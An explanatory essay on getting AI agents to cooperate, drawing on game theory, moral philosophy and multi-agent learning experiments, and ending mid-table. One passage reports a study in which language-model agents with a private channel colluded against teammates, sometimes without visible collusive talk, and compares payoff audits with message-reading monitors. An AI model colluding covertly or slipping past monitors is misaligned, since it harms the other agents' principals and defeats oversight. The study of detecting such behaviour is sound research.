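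These are early results on small learners, and they leave the hardest cases untested. Most of the experiments assume that each agent knows how fast an honest counterpart would learn. Clifton and Riché relaxed this assumption in another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent estimates the learning rate from the other's behaviour. They tested these agents against copies of themselves and against naive learners. They did not test them against an agent designed to cheat just rarely enough to go undetected, though a learning equilibrium has to withstand that agent too.

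They also admit that they needed a fair amount of tuning to get the results they wanted. One problem was equally good routes, which had also made the strict rule fail in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment. If the other agent took one optimal path to a coin and the cooperative model predicted another, the test would treat an honest agent as a defector. Clifton and Riché's tie-breaking term also helped here, because it made the policies more random and so kept the cooperative model from giving an honest move a probability close to zero. Principals could agree on a tie-breaking rule too, although each such rule brings their objective closer to a list of duties.

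### False accusations and missed cheating

If results are noisy, any test that sometimes catches cheats will also sometimes accuse honest parties. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price could mean that someone has overproduced or that demand has fallen.

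In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without a cartel, keep it there for a fixed time, and then restrict output again. With the right trigger price and duration, no firm gains by overproducing, so none does. But price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The firms can work out that nobody has cheated, yet they have to carry out the price war, because a firm that expected no price war would overproduce.

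In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, the firms start a price war about once a year and keep it up for ten weeks. The cartel therefore spends about a fifth of its time punishing firms that have done nothing wrong. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter also point out that the output with the highest joint profit may not be sustainable. A cartel that chooses its rules well will give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter.

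Principals can reduce these losses by demanding stronger evidence and punishing for longer. Suppose the players of Game 1 see only a noisy signal of whether both cooperated, and both defect for a fixed number of rounds after a bad signal. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

| | Weak evidence is enough | Strong evidence is required |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment when both cooperate | 10% | 2% |
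| Chance of punishment after a lone defection | 60% | 30% |
| Shortest punishment that deters | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
| Average payoff per round | 1.76 | 1.92 |

Requiring strong evidence before punishing misses more defections but gives both players a higher payoff, because they spend less time punishing each other by mistake. An economist's blog post, *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), quotes David Pearce as saying that punishing more readily but less severely will generally lose efficiency, because the looser test is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. The result holds only if the players are patient.

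The losses are so large partly because the signal doesn't indicate who deviated, so everyone has to be punished. If it did, the players could use a penance instead, although an innocent player would still sometimes be punished.

### Behaviour that fits more than one motive

More data can reduce errors due to noise, but it may never reveal why an agent behaves as it does. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) illustrates this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

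Suppose a responder rejects every offer below 20 percent of the money. It may dislike unfair treatment, or it may want a reputation that will bring it better offers later. In Clifton's model, the responder considers any offer below 40 percent unfair and rejects it if its value to the responder is less than the combined weight of these two motives. A responder with weights of 0.15 for fairness and 0.05 for reputation behaves exactly like one with weights of 0.05 and 0.15, because both pairs add up to 0.2, so observers can't tell the two apart however many games they watch.

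The difference matters once the situation changes. Suppose a proposer and the responder both know their game will never be repeated, so reputation no longer counts. A responder that cares mostly about fairness accepts only offers above 15 percent, while one that cares mostly about reputation accepts anything above 5 percent. A proposer who is 90 percent sure that reputation is the main motive does best by offering just over 5 percent. If the responder cares mostly about fairness, it rejects the offer and both get nothing.

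Agents in Game 1 raise the same difficulty. An agent with the total payoff as its built-in objective and a selfish agent that fears punishment may both cooperate in every round. If the principals use the welfare function only to choose an equilibrium, they don't need to know which is which while the threat lasts. If they rely on the agents to value the total, they may discover the difference only in a last round, when the selfish agent defects. (An agent in Game 2 may also depart from the agreed concert because it is following another fair rule.)

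Clifton adds that some agents will hide their motives, for instance by rejecting low offers to look tougher than they are. He suggests giving agents reasonable starting beliefs and having them consider many explanations that fit the evidence equally well. These precautions can keep an agent from being overconfident, but they can't supply the missing evidence.

### Newer agents

Researchers have since begun to study agents based on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses classifiers trained on noisy records of play to recognise strategies such as tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper cautions that the observed behaviour doesn't reflect genuine intentions or internal goals. Some strategies are also hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. For example, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce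 the same record until somebody defects.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some agents in a group with a common objective would form a coalition against the others. The agents had to schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients to maximize a joint score, and two of them were given a private channel. To detect collusion, Nakamura and colleagues measured whether the pair's choices served its own rewards better than the other agents' choices served theirs. They also had another language model read the conversations for signs of collusion.

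The two kinds of evidence often didn't match. When nobody had told the pair to collude, its advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the conversations looked clearly more collusive in only 2. This is weak evidence of hidden collusion, since about half the models would show some increase by chance. When the instructions told the pair to maximize its own joint reward, each measure rose in 15 of the 19. Some agents planned in conversation to collude but then often chose actions that weren't collusive, so a monitor that only read the messages would have flagged agents that did little harm.

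The joint score can also fail to reveal a coalition. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favour themselves without lowering the total. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage while the total stayed close to that of honest teams. This might not be a breach if the principals had agreed to maximize the sum, but it could be if they had agreed to maximize the product or the minimum. Nakamura and colleagues note that their method assumes the auditor knows who belongs to the coalition, and that it detects behaviour, not intent.

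Agents may also have to rely on reports that are false. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), language-model agents play a repeated Stag Hunt and see public reports of each other's choices, some of which are corrupted. Under the paper's benchmark decision rule, an agent that sees less cooperation expects less of it and may switch to hunting hare. A few false reports could therefore lead honest agents to stop cooperating.

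Accurate information doesn't help if agents punish the wrong party. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had small language models play a game in which everyone chooses how many tokens to put into a common pot, sees what the others put in, and can then punish them. In the human study that the paper uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who had contributed *more*, and they showed almost no tendency to retaliate against players who had punished them. The models are far smaller than the leading systems, so the result is weak evidence of how those would behave.

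## Shared aims, incompatible plans

Agents can miss a welfare optimum even when all of them are trying to reach it. Suppose two plans for a dry year tie for the top score under the two towns' formula. In one, the upstream town waters its fields in June and leaves the river high in July. The other swaps the months. If the managers prepare for different plans, the harvest and the catch both suffer, although neither manager has broken the agreement. The same can happen when principals choose different but fair welfare functions, or when their agents start from different beliefs.

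### Two people and two buttons

The philosopher Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. Both want the best overall result, so each cell needs only one number:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

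If Poof doesn't push, Whiff can get 6 by not pushing or 0 by pushing, so he does best not to push. The same is true for Poof if Whiff doesn't push. When neither pushes, each is therefore doing the best he can given what the other does, even though they would get 10 if both pushed. Each would also be doing his best if both pushed, so the instruction to do whatever has the best results, given what others do, allows either outcome. Giving two agents the same built-in objective therefore doesn't settle which equilibrium they will reach.

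Regan accepts that both should obviously push, but he denies that this follows from the principle they are applying. Under that principle, Whiff and Poof should each push only if the other does. A defender of the principle still has to explain how it, and not just common sense, supports pushing.

This example has a single best outcome, which makes it fairly easy. In another of Regan's examples, two outcomes tie for best:

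| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 4 | 0 |

Here exactly one of them should push, but nothing about the situation indicates which. If both follow the same non-random rule, they do the same thing and get at most 3. If each independently pushes with probability 4/5, they average 3.2, the most that any shared probability can achieve. Two copies of the same program would face this limit too. To be sure of 4, they need some difference between them that both can use, such as a rule that the upstream party pushes.

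### Co-operating with whoever co-operates

Regan's solution, which he calls co-operative utilitarianism, tells each person to do the following:

1. Be ready to join in producing the best result.
2. Work out who else is willing and able to join.
3. Work out what everyone else will do.
4. Find the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do.
5. Do one's own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both do this correctly, they push. If Poof won't join or push, Whiff is a group of one and doesn't push either, so the result is 6 instead of 0. However many people follow the theory correctly, they achieve the best result available to them as a group. Regan calls a theory with this property adaptable.

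Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can be adaptable. A theory that evaluates only acts can't distinguish a Poof who refuses to co-operate from one who would have pushed if he had expected Whiff to push. An adaptable theory must also specify how people should reach their decisions.

The hard step is working out who else is willing. Whiff must know that Poof is willing, that Poof has recognised Whiff as willing, and so on. If each mistakes the other for someone unwilling, neither pushes and the outcome is again worth only 6. In Regan's full procedure, everyone starts by treating all the others as possible partners, drops anyone who makes a mistake, and checks again until those who remain all stop together. If several plans tie for best, each person picks one provisionally, and they all try again until their picks match.

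Regan admits that the theory can't completely explain how the group stops at the same moment, and that in most cases his method for breaking ties is not remotely practical. He expects people to use a shorter version without the repeated checks, but that version no longer guarantees the best result.

### Predicting the other person

Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, argues that such a complicated theory is unnecessary. He distinguishes what would be right if one knew all the facts from what is right given the evidence, and only the second can guide a decision. Whiff therefore has to estimate the probability q that Poof will push. Pushing is worth 10q on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − q), so Whiff should push if q is above 3/8, as it is when he thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not.

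In practice Whiff can be more confident than that, because the best outcome is a focal point in Schelling's sense, an obvious one to coordinate on. Parfit adds that if neither pushes, they have together acted wrongly, although each acted rightly on his own. He thinks this one claim could replace the second half of Regan's book.

The most obvious outcome is not always the best one. Parfit gives the example of two rescuers who must choose the same plan without communicating. Plan A saves nine lives, plans B and C save ten each, and choosing different plans saves nobody. Nothing distinguishes B from C, so both rescuers should choose A. This saves one person fewer than B or C would, but if each rescuer picked between B and C at random, they would have an even chance of saving nobody.

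Evidence can also mislead. In another of Parfit's examples, a credible joker tells each person that the other will aim for the second-best outcome, so both reasonably aim for it too. Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory, and argues that people who follow their evidence will generally do better than people who ignore it. This is a good defence of a moral theory, but principals designing agents want to avoid the bad result whoever is to blame, and they can name the plan before the agents meet.

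### Asking what we should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed another answer, known as team reasoning. A person who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out which combination of actions is best for the group, and then does their part. Whiff sees that he and Poof do best if both push, so he pushes. He doesn't have to predict what Poof will do, which would depend on what Poof predicts about him.

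*Theories of Team Agency* (2007) presents team reasoning as a set of explicit rules for inferring how to act from premises about the situation and the agents' aims. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) argues that standard game theory can't explain why people choose the outcome that is best for everyone, even when their interests coincide. It also argues that choosing that outcome can be rational for a person who identifies with the group.

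If Poof doesn't think of himself as part of a team and leaves his button alone, they both get 0 even if Whiff reasons as a team member. When Whiff isn't sure how Poof reasons, he still needs at least a three-in-eight chance that Poof will push. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when it is not common knowledge who belongs to the team, and about where the team's goal comes from.

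Team reasoning is more than caring about the group. Whiff and Poof already want the same thing but still face two equilibria. Most theorists of team reasoning think no plausible change in what people value would give the same recommendations as team reasoning. If they are right, principals who want their agents to use team reasoning have to design how the agents make decisions as well as what they value.

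Even a team that cooperates perfectly needs to agree on a welfare objective, because different objectives can lead to different outcomes. In Game 2, maximizing the sum of the players' payoffs leads to B, while maximizing the lowest payoff leads to S.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

As noted earlier, agents in Game 2 that maximize different welfare functions can both end up with 0. Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents fail in this way. They used four environments, two of which had a single obvious form of cooperation:

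| Environment | Can a player gain by defecting? | Do fair rules conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Repeated Game 2 | no | yes |
| Asymmetric coin game | yes | yes |

In the asymmetric coin game, two coins appear on a grid at the same time. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the same colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest if they always collect the cooperation coin, but one player benefits from it more than the other. Under a rule that also gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged player could take a disagreement coin now and then.

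The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. One was LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function. The other was a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which cooperates until its partner has gained too much by departing from the agreed policy. In this version, a principal can choose the welfare function, and the agent punishes its partner by keeping the partner's reward as low as possible. The researchers had some of these agents maximize the sum of the players' rewards, and others the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

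Stastny and colleagues then compared self-play, in which agents play the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play agents from separate training runs. The score is 0 if cooperation fails and 1 if the outcome is optimal according to at least one of the welfare functions in use.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play, where they were paired with agents trained separately. In the two environments where fair rules conflict, cross-play scores fell slightly between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. The slight fall suggests that sharing a welfare function isn't enough to fully coordinate separately trained agents.

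LOLA agents had the same difficulty even though they were not given a welfare function. In repeated Game 2, some training runs settled on one concert and some on the other, so agents from different runs could choose different concerts. A principal may therefore deploy an agent that follows a particular idea of fairness the principal did not choose. The problem was smaller in the asymmetric coin game, where LOLA mostly learned egalitarian policies and pairing agents from different runs did little additional harm.

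An agent can also mistake a partner's use of a different fair rule for cheating. In the asymmetric coin game, a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent punished some moves that served a different impartial welfare function. In repeated Game 2, the agent doesn't punish a partner who goes to S when the agent expects them to meet at B, because the partner gets 0 instead of 1 and so hasn't profited from deviating. But the agent has no other way to respond, so it keeps going to B alone.

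### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving an agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set. If its partner appears to be following a different fair rule, the agent picks again from the set at random. It punishes its partner only after ruling out this kind of disagreement.

Random choice helps because if two agents always adopted each other's rule, they could swap concerts forever. If two agents in Game 2 both accept the sum and the minimum, and choose between them again with equal probability after each missed concert, they have an even chance of meeting each time and miss one concert on average. If they accepted ten rules that each led to a different outcome, they would miss nine on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with many rules should favour the ones their partner is more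 likely to be using.

In repeated Game 2, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. The cross-play scores in the asymmetric coin game were:

| | Second agent accepts the sum | Second agent accepts the inequality-averse function | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent accepts the inequality-averse function** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
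| **First agent accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Mismatched objectives almost eliminated cooperation when the first player maximized the sum and the second was averse to inequality, but did little harm when the objectives were swapped. The likely reason is that the second player is at a disadvantage. If it values equality, it takes extra coins, and a partner that maximizes the sum punishes it. If only the advantaged player values equality, it is willing to allow extra coins, but the other player never tries to take them.

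Making either agent flexible restored most of the lost score. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent accepted both functions, and to 0.91 when the first did. But an outcome scores high if it is optimal under either function, so these figures don't show which principal's goal was met.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's rule. Suppose Player 1's principal in repeated Game 2 can deploy an agent that insists on the sum or one that also accepts the minimum. Player 2's principal can deploy an agent that insists on the minimum or one that also accepts the sum. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, and the first few missed concerts don't matter, the principals' average payoffs are:

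| | Player 2's agent is flexible | Player 2's agent insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1's agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each principal wants a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn. The principals now disagree about whose agent should be flexible instead of about fairness. Stastny and colleagues say that replacing an agent's single welfare function with a set that includes it makes neither player worse off. In the table, this is true when the other agent is stubborn, but Player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3 when the other agent is flexible.

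A cleverer design can't remove this trade-off completely. Suppose that two agents following the sum are in equilibrium at B, and two agents following the minimum are in equilibrium at S. If Player 1's agent follows the sum while Player 2's follows the minimum, Player 1 can't average more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by switching to a sum-following agent from the equilibrium at S. By the same reasoning applied to the equilibrium at B, Player 2 can't average more than 1.

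To keep within both limits, the players must miss at least a third of the concerts. At best, they meet at B a third of the time and at S a third. If an agent does better than this against other fair rules, its rule is no longer in equilibrium, and its partner can exploit it.

Principals who can talk beforehand could agree on a procedure for resolving such disagreements, like letting a public coin toss decide which welfare function applies. Stastny and colleagues call a norm for choosing among norms a higher-order norm. The principals might disagree about the procedure too, but the coin toss gives both of them more than they get when both agents are stubborn.

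### A real threat mistaken for a bluff

These experiments assume that the agents share a correct model of their situation, including each other's rewards. Real agents may have different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Agents may fail to reach a bargain because they have different models of their situation, a possibility that *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) calls the "prior selection problem".

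A party may commit itself because it overestimates how credible the other side will find the commitment, as in Clifton's example of a threat, discussed earlier. Suppose Player 2 in Game 2 announces that it has irrevocably committed itself to S. Player 1 then chooses, and Player 2 sees that choice before making its own. If the announcement is a bluff and Player 1 chooses B, Player 2 will choose B too.

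Let p be the probability that Player 1 assigns to the commitment being real. Going to B is worth 4(1 − p) to Player 1 and going to S is worth 2, so Player 1 gives in only if p is above 1/2. Player 2 gains from a real commitment only if Player 1 gives in. If Player 2 thinks p is 0.58, it will commit. But if p is actually 0.47, Player 1 will go to B, Player 2 will go to S, and both will get 0.

Two sensible agents can arrive at these different figures from the same evidence. Suppose both know that in ten similar cases, six commitments were real and four were bluffs. An agent that starts out thinking every rate of real commitments is equally likely will put the probability that a new commitment is real at 7/12, or 58 percent. An agent that starts out more sceptical, as if it had seen three more bluffs, will put it at 7/15, or 47 percent. With 60 real commitments in 100 cases, both would be close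 to 60 percent, but parties rarely have so many comparable cases.

Principals who design agents can negotiate over what those agents believe, because they can choose how the agents form beliefs, whereas people can't usually change their own beliefs by agreement. Clifton suggests that the principals agree in advance on a way to measure how well a belief fits the public evidence, and have both agents adopt the belief that fits best. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would work poorly, because the target of a threat has a reason to understate how credible it finds the threat.

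The principals may also prefer different methods. In this example, a method that gives 7/15 discourages Player 2 from committing, so they meet at B and Player 1 gets 4. A method that gives 7/12 leads to S, where Player 1 gets 2. Player 2 prefers the second method for the same reason it prefers the minimum to the sum.

### Agreeing on a model of the game

Agents can also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose both agents in Game 2 maximize the sum of the players' payoffs, but Player 2's agent mistakenly estimates that B is worth only 2.6 to Player 1. It calculates a total of 3.6 at B and 4 at S, so it goes to S. Player 1's agent has the correct figures and goes to B. Both get 0, although they have the same welfare function and neither has cheated.

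Clifton proposes that agents first agree on a common model of the game and then use it to choose what to do. In one version, the agents report their estimates and average them. Here the average value of B to Player 1 is 3.3, which makes the total at B 4.3, so both go to B.

This gives the agents a reason to misreport. If Player 2's agent claims that B is worth only 1.8 to Player 1, the average is 2.9 and the total at B is 3.9. Both agents then go to S, and Player 2 gets 2 instead of 1. As a safeguard, Clifton has each agent reject the common model if the other's report differs too much from its own.

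In this example, a limit of 1.5 would allow the honest report of 2.6 and reject any report low enough to change the result. But it would also reject honest reports that differed by 2, and the agents would then go to different concerts. Clifton acknowledges that agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model, because occasional refusals are needed to keep them honest.

He illustrates the method with a noisy version of Chicken, in which each agent sees the payoffs with random errors. By default, each agent plays its part in whichever equilibrium has the higher total payoff by its own estimates, and both drive straight a quarter of the time. He then simulates agents that share their estimates and can distort them in their own favour, and looks for amounts of distortion that neither principal would want to change.

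He found one such combination, but he had used trial and error to set the limit for rejecting reports. He also calls it a "massive idealization" to treat AI developers as choosing agents that are in equilibrium. The simulation makes the proposal more precise but provides little evidence of how well the proposal would work outside a small game with a known kind of error.

Agents with a common model can still end up in conflict. One side may keep its strength secret or be unable to credibly promise not to attack. The agents may also share a mistake. In Clifton's example, agents underestimate the risk of a false alarm about a nuclear launch and therefore put their weapons on sensitive triggers.

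The principals also have to agree to use this method, and in doing so they face the same problems of choosing an equilibrium and a prior. Clifton is unsure how much the method could help if AI developers don't coordinate.

### Is the problem just not knowing one's partner?

Rohin Shah preferred to describe these problems more simply, by saying that an agent's best action depends on who its partner is, and that an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. He thought that talk of priors and equilibria added little and encouraged solutions that depend on agents behaving optimally, which real agents won't do.

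Clifton replied that principals who design agents have an advantage over strangers, because they can coordinate beforehand so that each agent knows what kind of partner it will meet. They can choose the plan, the welfare function and the method for forming beliefs.

Shah suggested a single shared agent, but also pointed out that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner. In the example where Player 2 committed to S, it wouldn't have done so if it had known that Player 1 put the probability at 47 percent, and the players would have met at B.

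Another commenter argued that principals will often fall between these extremes. They may be able to agree on some things but not on every situation their agents could encounter, so they may know a good deal about each other and still have trouble coordinating. It will sometimes be easier to agree on a prior and sometimes easier to build agents that can cope with different priors.

The two towns, for example, can easily agree to maximize the sum, to use the upstream town's plan when two plans tie, and to rely on the same flood forecast. But if a landslide creates a choice that these rules don't cover, each manager has to guess what the other will do. The more readily one manager adapts, the more the other can gain by refusing to adapt.

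## Compliance without punishment

Principals can punish a deviation only if they detect it, are willing to hurt whoever deviated, and have later rounds in which to do so. They can avoid some of these requirements by handing control to one shared agent, signing binding contracts, or deploying agents that can read each other's instructions. They may also avoid some of them if they reason so similarly that each expects the others to decide as it does. Each method has its own requirements.

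### One agent for everyone

The two towns could merge their water boards and give one manager control of every gate. In Game 1, a single agent that makes both moves only has to compare the four cells of the table. If it maximizes the sum of the two payoffs, it picks mutual cooperation even in a single round, and there is no second player who could deviate.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these losses, but the merged company has to keep watching managers who have interests of their own. Dai argued that AI systems could merge without this drawback. Two systems would build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, and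 would transfer all their information and assets to it. They would need to check only once, during construction, that the new system will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running.

The principals still have to want to take part, but only when they hand over control. In the earlier game, Player 1 can give up 1 to raise Player 2's payoff by 3. No threat of punishment can make Player 1 do this for nothing in return, and Player 1 wouldn't hand control to a joint agent on those terms either. But if a coin toss after the handover decides who is Player 1, each party expects 1 on average, so both gain by signing. Whoever becomes Player 1 would then like to leave but can't. A joint agent can therefore carry out bargains that threats could not sustain. Because the parties can't leave, a mistake in the welfare function may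 also be impossible to undo.

During the handover, one side might transfer its assets while the other keeps its own. To limit this risk, the parties could transfer their assets in a hundred equal steps, each waiting for the other before continuing, so that a cheat gains at most one percent of the other side's assets. This works for money or computing power but less well for weapons, because a party that has given up half of its weapons may already be too weak to make the other side hand over the rest.

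Clifton doubted that principals would build a single agent together because he expected logistical and political obstacles, so working out the case with several agents seemed safer to him. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* adds an obstacle that applies to AI systems. A system that people can shut down or change may be unable to merge with one that nobody controls in this way. A principal that insists on keeping control of its agent may therefore have to give up merging.

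### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob own a cake, and a robot that serves them both will divide it. Alice is 90 percent sure the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, while Bob is 90 percent sure the tint will be green. They could bet on the tint, with Alice getting the whole cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green. If each values a cake at 1 and half a cake at 0.5, each expects 0.9 from the bet, so both prefer it to an even split. But if the robot maximizes the sum of their values using a single probability q for red, it values the bet at q for Alice and 1 − q for Bob. The total is 1 for any q, the same as for an even split, so the robot has no reason to prefer the bet.

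The example comes from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). A whole cake is worth 30 to either party, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet and 20 from the split, so both prefer the bet. A robot with a single belief would rate the bet as worse, because it yields a total of 30 whoever wins, while the split yields 40.

Critch derived a condition that every Pareto-optimal policy must satisfy when one agent acts over time for parties with different beliefs. At each step, for some fixed starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent maximizes

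w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

Here o is everything the agent has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability the first party's beliefs assigned to those observations, given the agent's actions, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the payoff this party would now expect under its own beliefs. The agent therefore has to judge each party's expected payoff by that party's beliefs and shift weight toward the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

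If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the tint is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Using that ratio, giving Alice the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, splitting it scores 200, and giving it to Bob scores 30. So Alice gets the cake, as the bet requires. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the weights never shift and the formula becomes Harsanyi's weighted sum.

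The proof treats the robot as if it were unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her payoff counts. In the other, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are the robot's initial probabilities for the two worlds, and they shift as the robot updates those probabilities on evidence. Critch stresses that the two worlds are a fiction, since nobody can learn whose wishes ought to count from the color of a cake.

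If both parties think the tints are independent, a second red tint would make the weights 81 to 1, and ten in a row would make them about 3.5 billion to 1. Bob would then have almost no influence, although he would want cake as much as ever. He accepted this risk because he expected to win, but he may regret it. The agreement therefore holds only if he can't take back his share of the robot.

Critch's theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. It allows a policy that gives Bob no weight from the start, and it doesn't guarantee that either party gets as much as they could without an agreement. The parties also have a reason to misreport their beliefs. However, they can use the weights to trade. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that agents could transfer weight to each other instead of money, and Critch suggests that one party might give up some weight in return for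 information.

Some economists would reject the bet even though both parties want it. Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity", because the parties agree on what to do only for reasons that contradict each other. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of a duel that both men want to fight because each is confident of winning. They proposed that a group should defer to its members' unanimous preferences only when the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this rule, the group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, using an average of their beliefs. Dai's proposal for merging AI systems had also averaged their beliefs. If the robot averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs, it assigns red and green equal probability and splits the cake.

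The objection is strong when a government or an impartial adviser is choosing, because the chooser knows that somebody will end up with nothing. It is weaker when the principals are deciding what to sign. Each principal judges the agreement by its own beliefs, and if the joint agent refuses the bet, the principals can make that bet privately.

But Alice should ask why Bob is confident of the opposite. If he has tested the camera and she hasn't, his opinion is evidence, and she should revise her own before she bets. Critch assumes the parties have already made such revisions and still disagree. He calls this assumption unrealistic when one party knows the other has seen things it has not.

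### Contracts that change the payoffs

Principals who keep separate agents can change what those agents gain by deviating. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, start from a Prisoner's Dilemma that is identical to Game 1 except that every payoff is 3 lower. The players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. In Game 1, the payoffs become:

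| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and any fine above 1 has the same effect. Both have a reason to sign, because they get 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it. The contract works in a single round and with players who don't care about the future.

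Christoffersen and colleagues extend this to a large class of games. One agent proposes a contract that specifies payments for each situation and combination of actions, and possibly a fee for signing. If any other agent rejects it, they all play the original game. If everyone can observe everything and the contracts can be detailed enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the total payoff. This is because the proposer offers the others just enough to make them sign and keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

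As a result, the proposer gets the entire gain. In Game 1, Player 1 could charge Player 2 a signing fee of 1, leaving Player 1 with 3 and Player 2 with 1, no more than Player 2 would get by refusing. In Game 2, suppose the players will meet at S if they don't sign. Player 1 would propose meeting at B and paying 1 to Player 2, for payoffs of 3 and 2. Player 2 would also propose B, but with a payment of 2, for payoffs of 2 and 3. The players would no longer disagree about which concert to attend, but they would have to decide who proposes the contract.

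Letting every party propose contracts doesn't solve this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that with two or more proposers, equilibria can fall short of the highest total welfare, because an agent may use one contract to improve its position before another agent proposes the next one. Designers who want fairer terms can limit the payments, though this may lower total welfare.

The experiments used learning agents in groups of two, four and eight. In one game, called Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Under the contract, the other agents paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In another game, an ambulance that loses 100 for every moment of delay is stuck behind cars that lose only 1. The cars gain nothing by letting it pass unless the ambulance pays them.

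In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total payoff at every group size, while agents that could only give each other gifts kept defecting. In the harder games, ordinary training often produced poor contracts, so the agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts and only then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the three most complex games, groups trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in one case, where two agents had enough apples to stay out of each other's way.

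This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems of how close the groups came to the best result, because they sometimes beat the controller, so it can't have found the best plan either. The researchers also wrote the contracts themselves and left only one number open, such as the payment for each piece of waste. Agents that had to work out what to put in a contract would have a much harder task.

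In this model, the payments are part of the agents' rewards, so nobody can break a contract. Real principals need a court to enforce payment or a bank to hold deposits, and somebody has to make sure the court or bank does its job. A bank that held the two towns' deposits could pay out according to the gate readings, but it would have as much trouble as an inspector judging whether a manager had maximized the welfare function.

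### Paying the other side's agent

Payments can also help principals who have no joint contract. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each principal decides how much its agent will pay the others after each possible outcome. The agents then play the game many times and learn from what they earn. In the long run, each does at least as well on average as it would have by always taking its best single action. Without payments, such agents learn to defect in Game 1.

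Suppose Principal 1 has its agent pay 1.1 whenever the other agent cooperates. Principal 2's agent learns to cooperate, because against a defector it now gets 1.1 for cooperating and only 1 for defecting. Principal 1's agent keeps defecting and gets 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the total is only 3. Principal 2 can do better by making the same offer, because Principal 1's agent will then cooperate too.

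| Who pays 1.1 for cooperation | What the agents learn to do | Payoffs |
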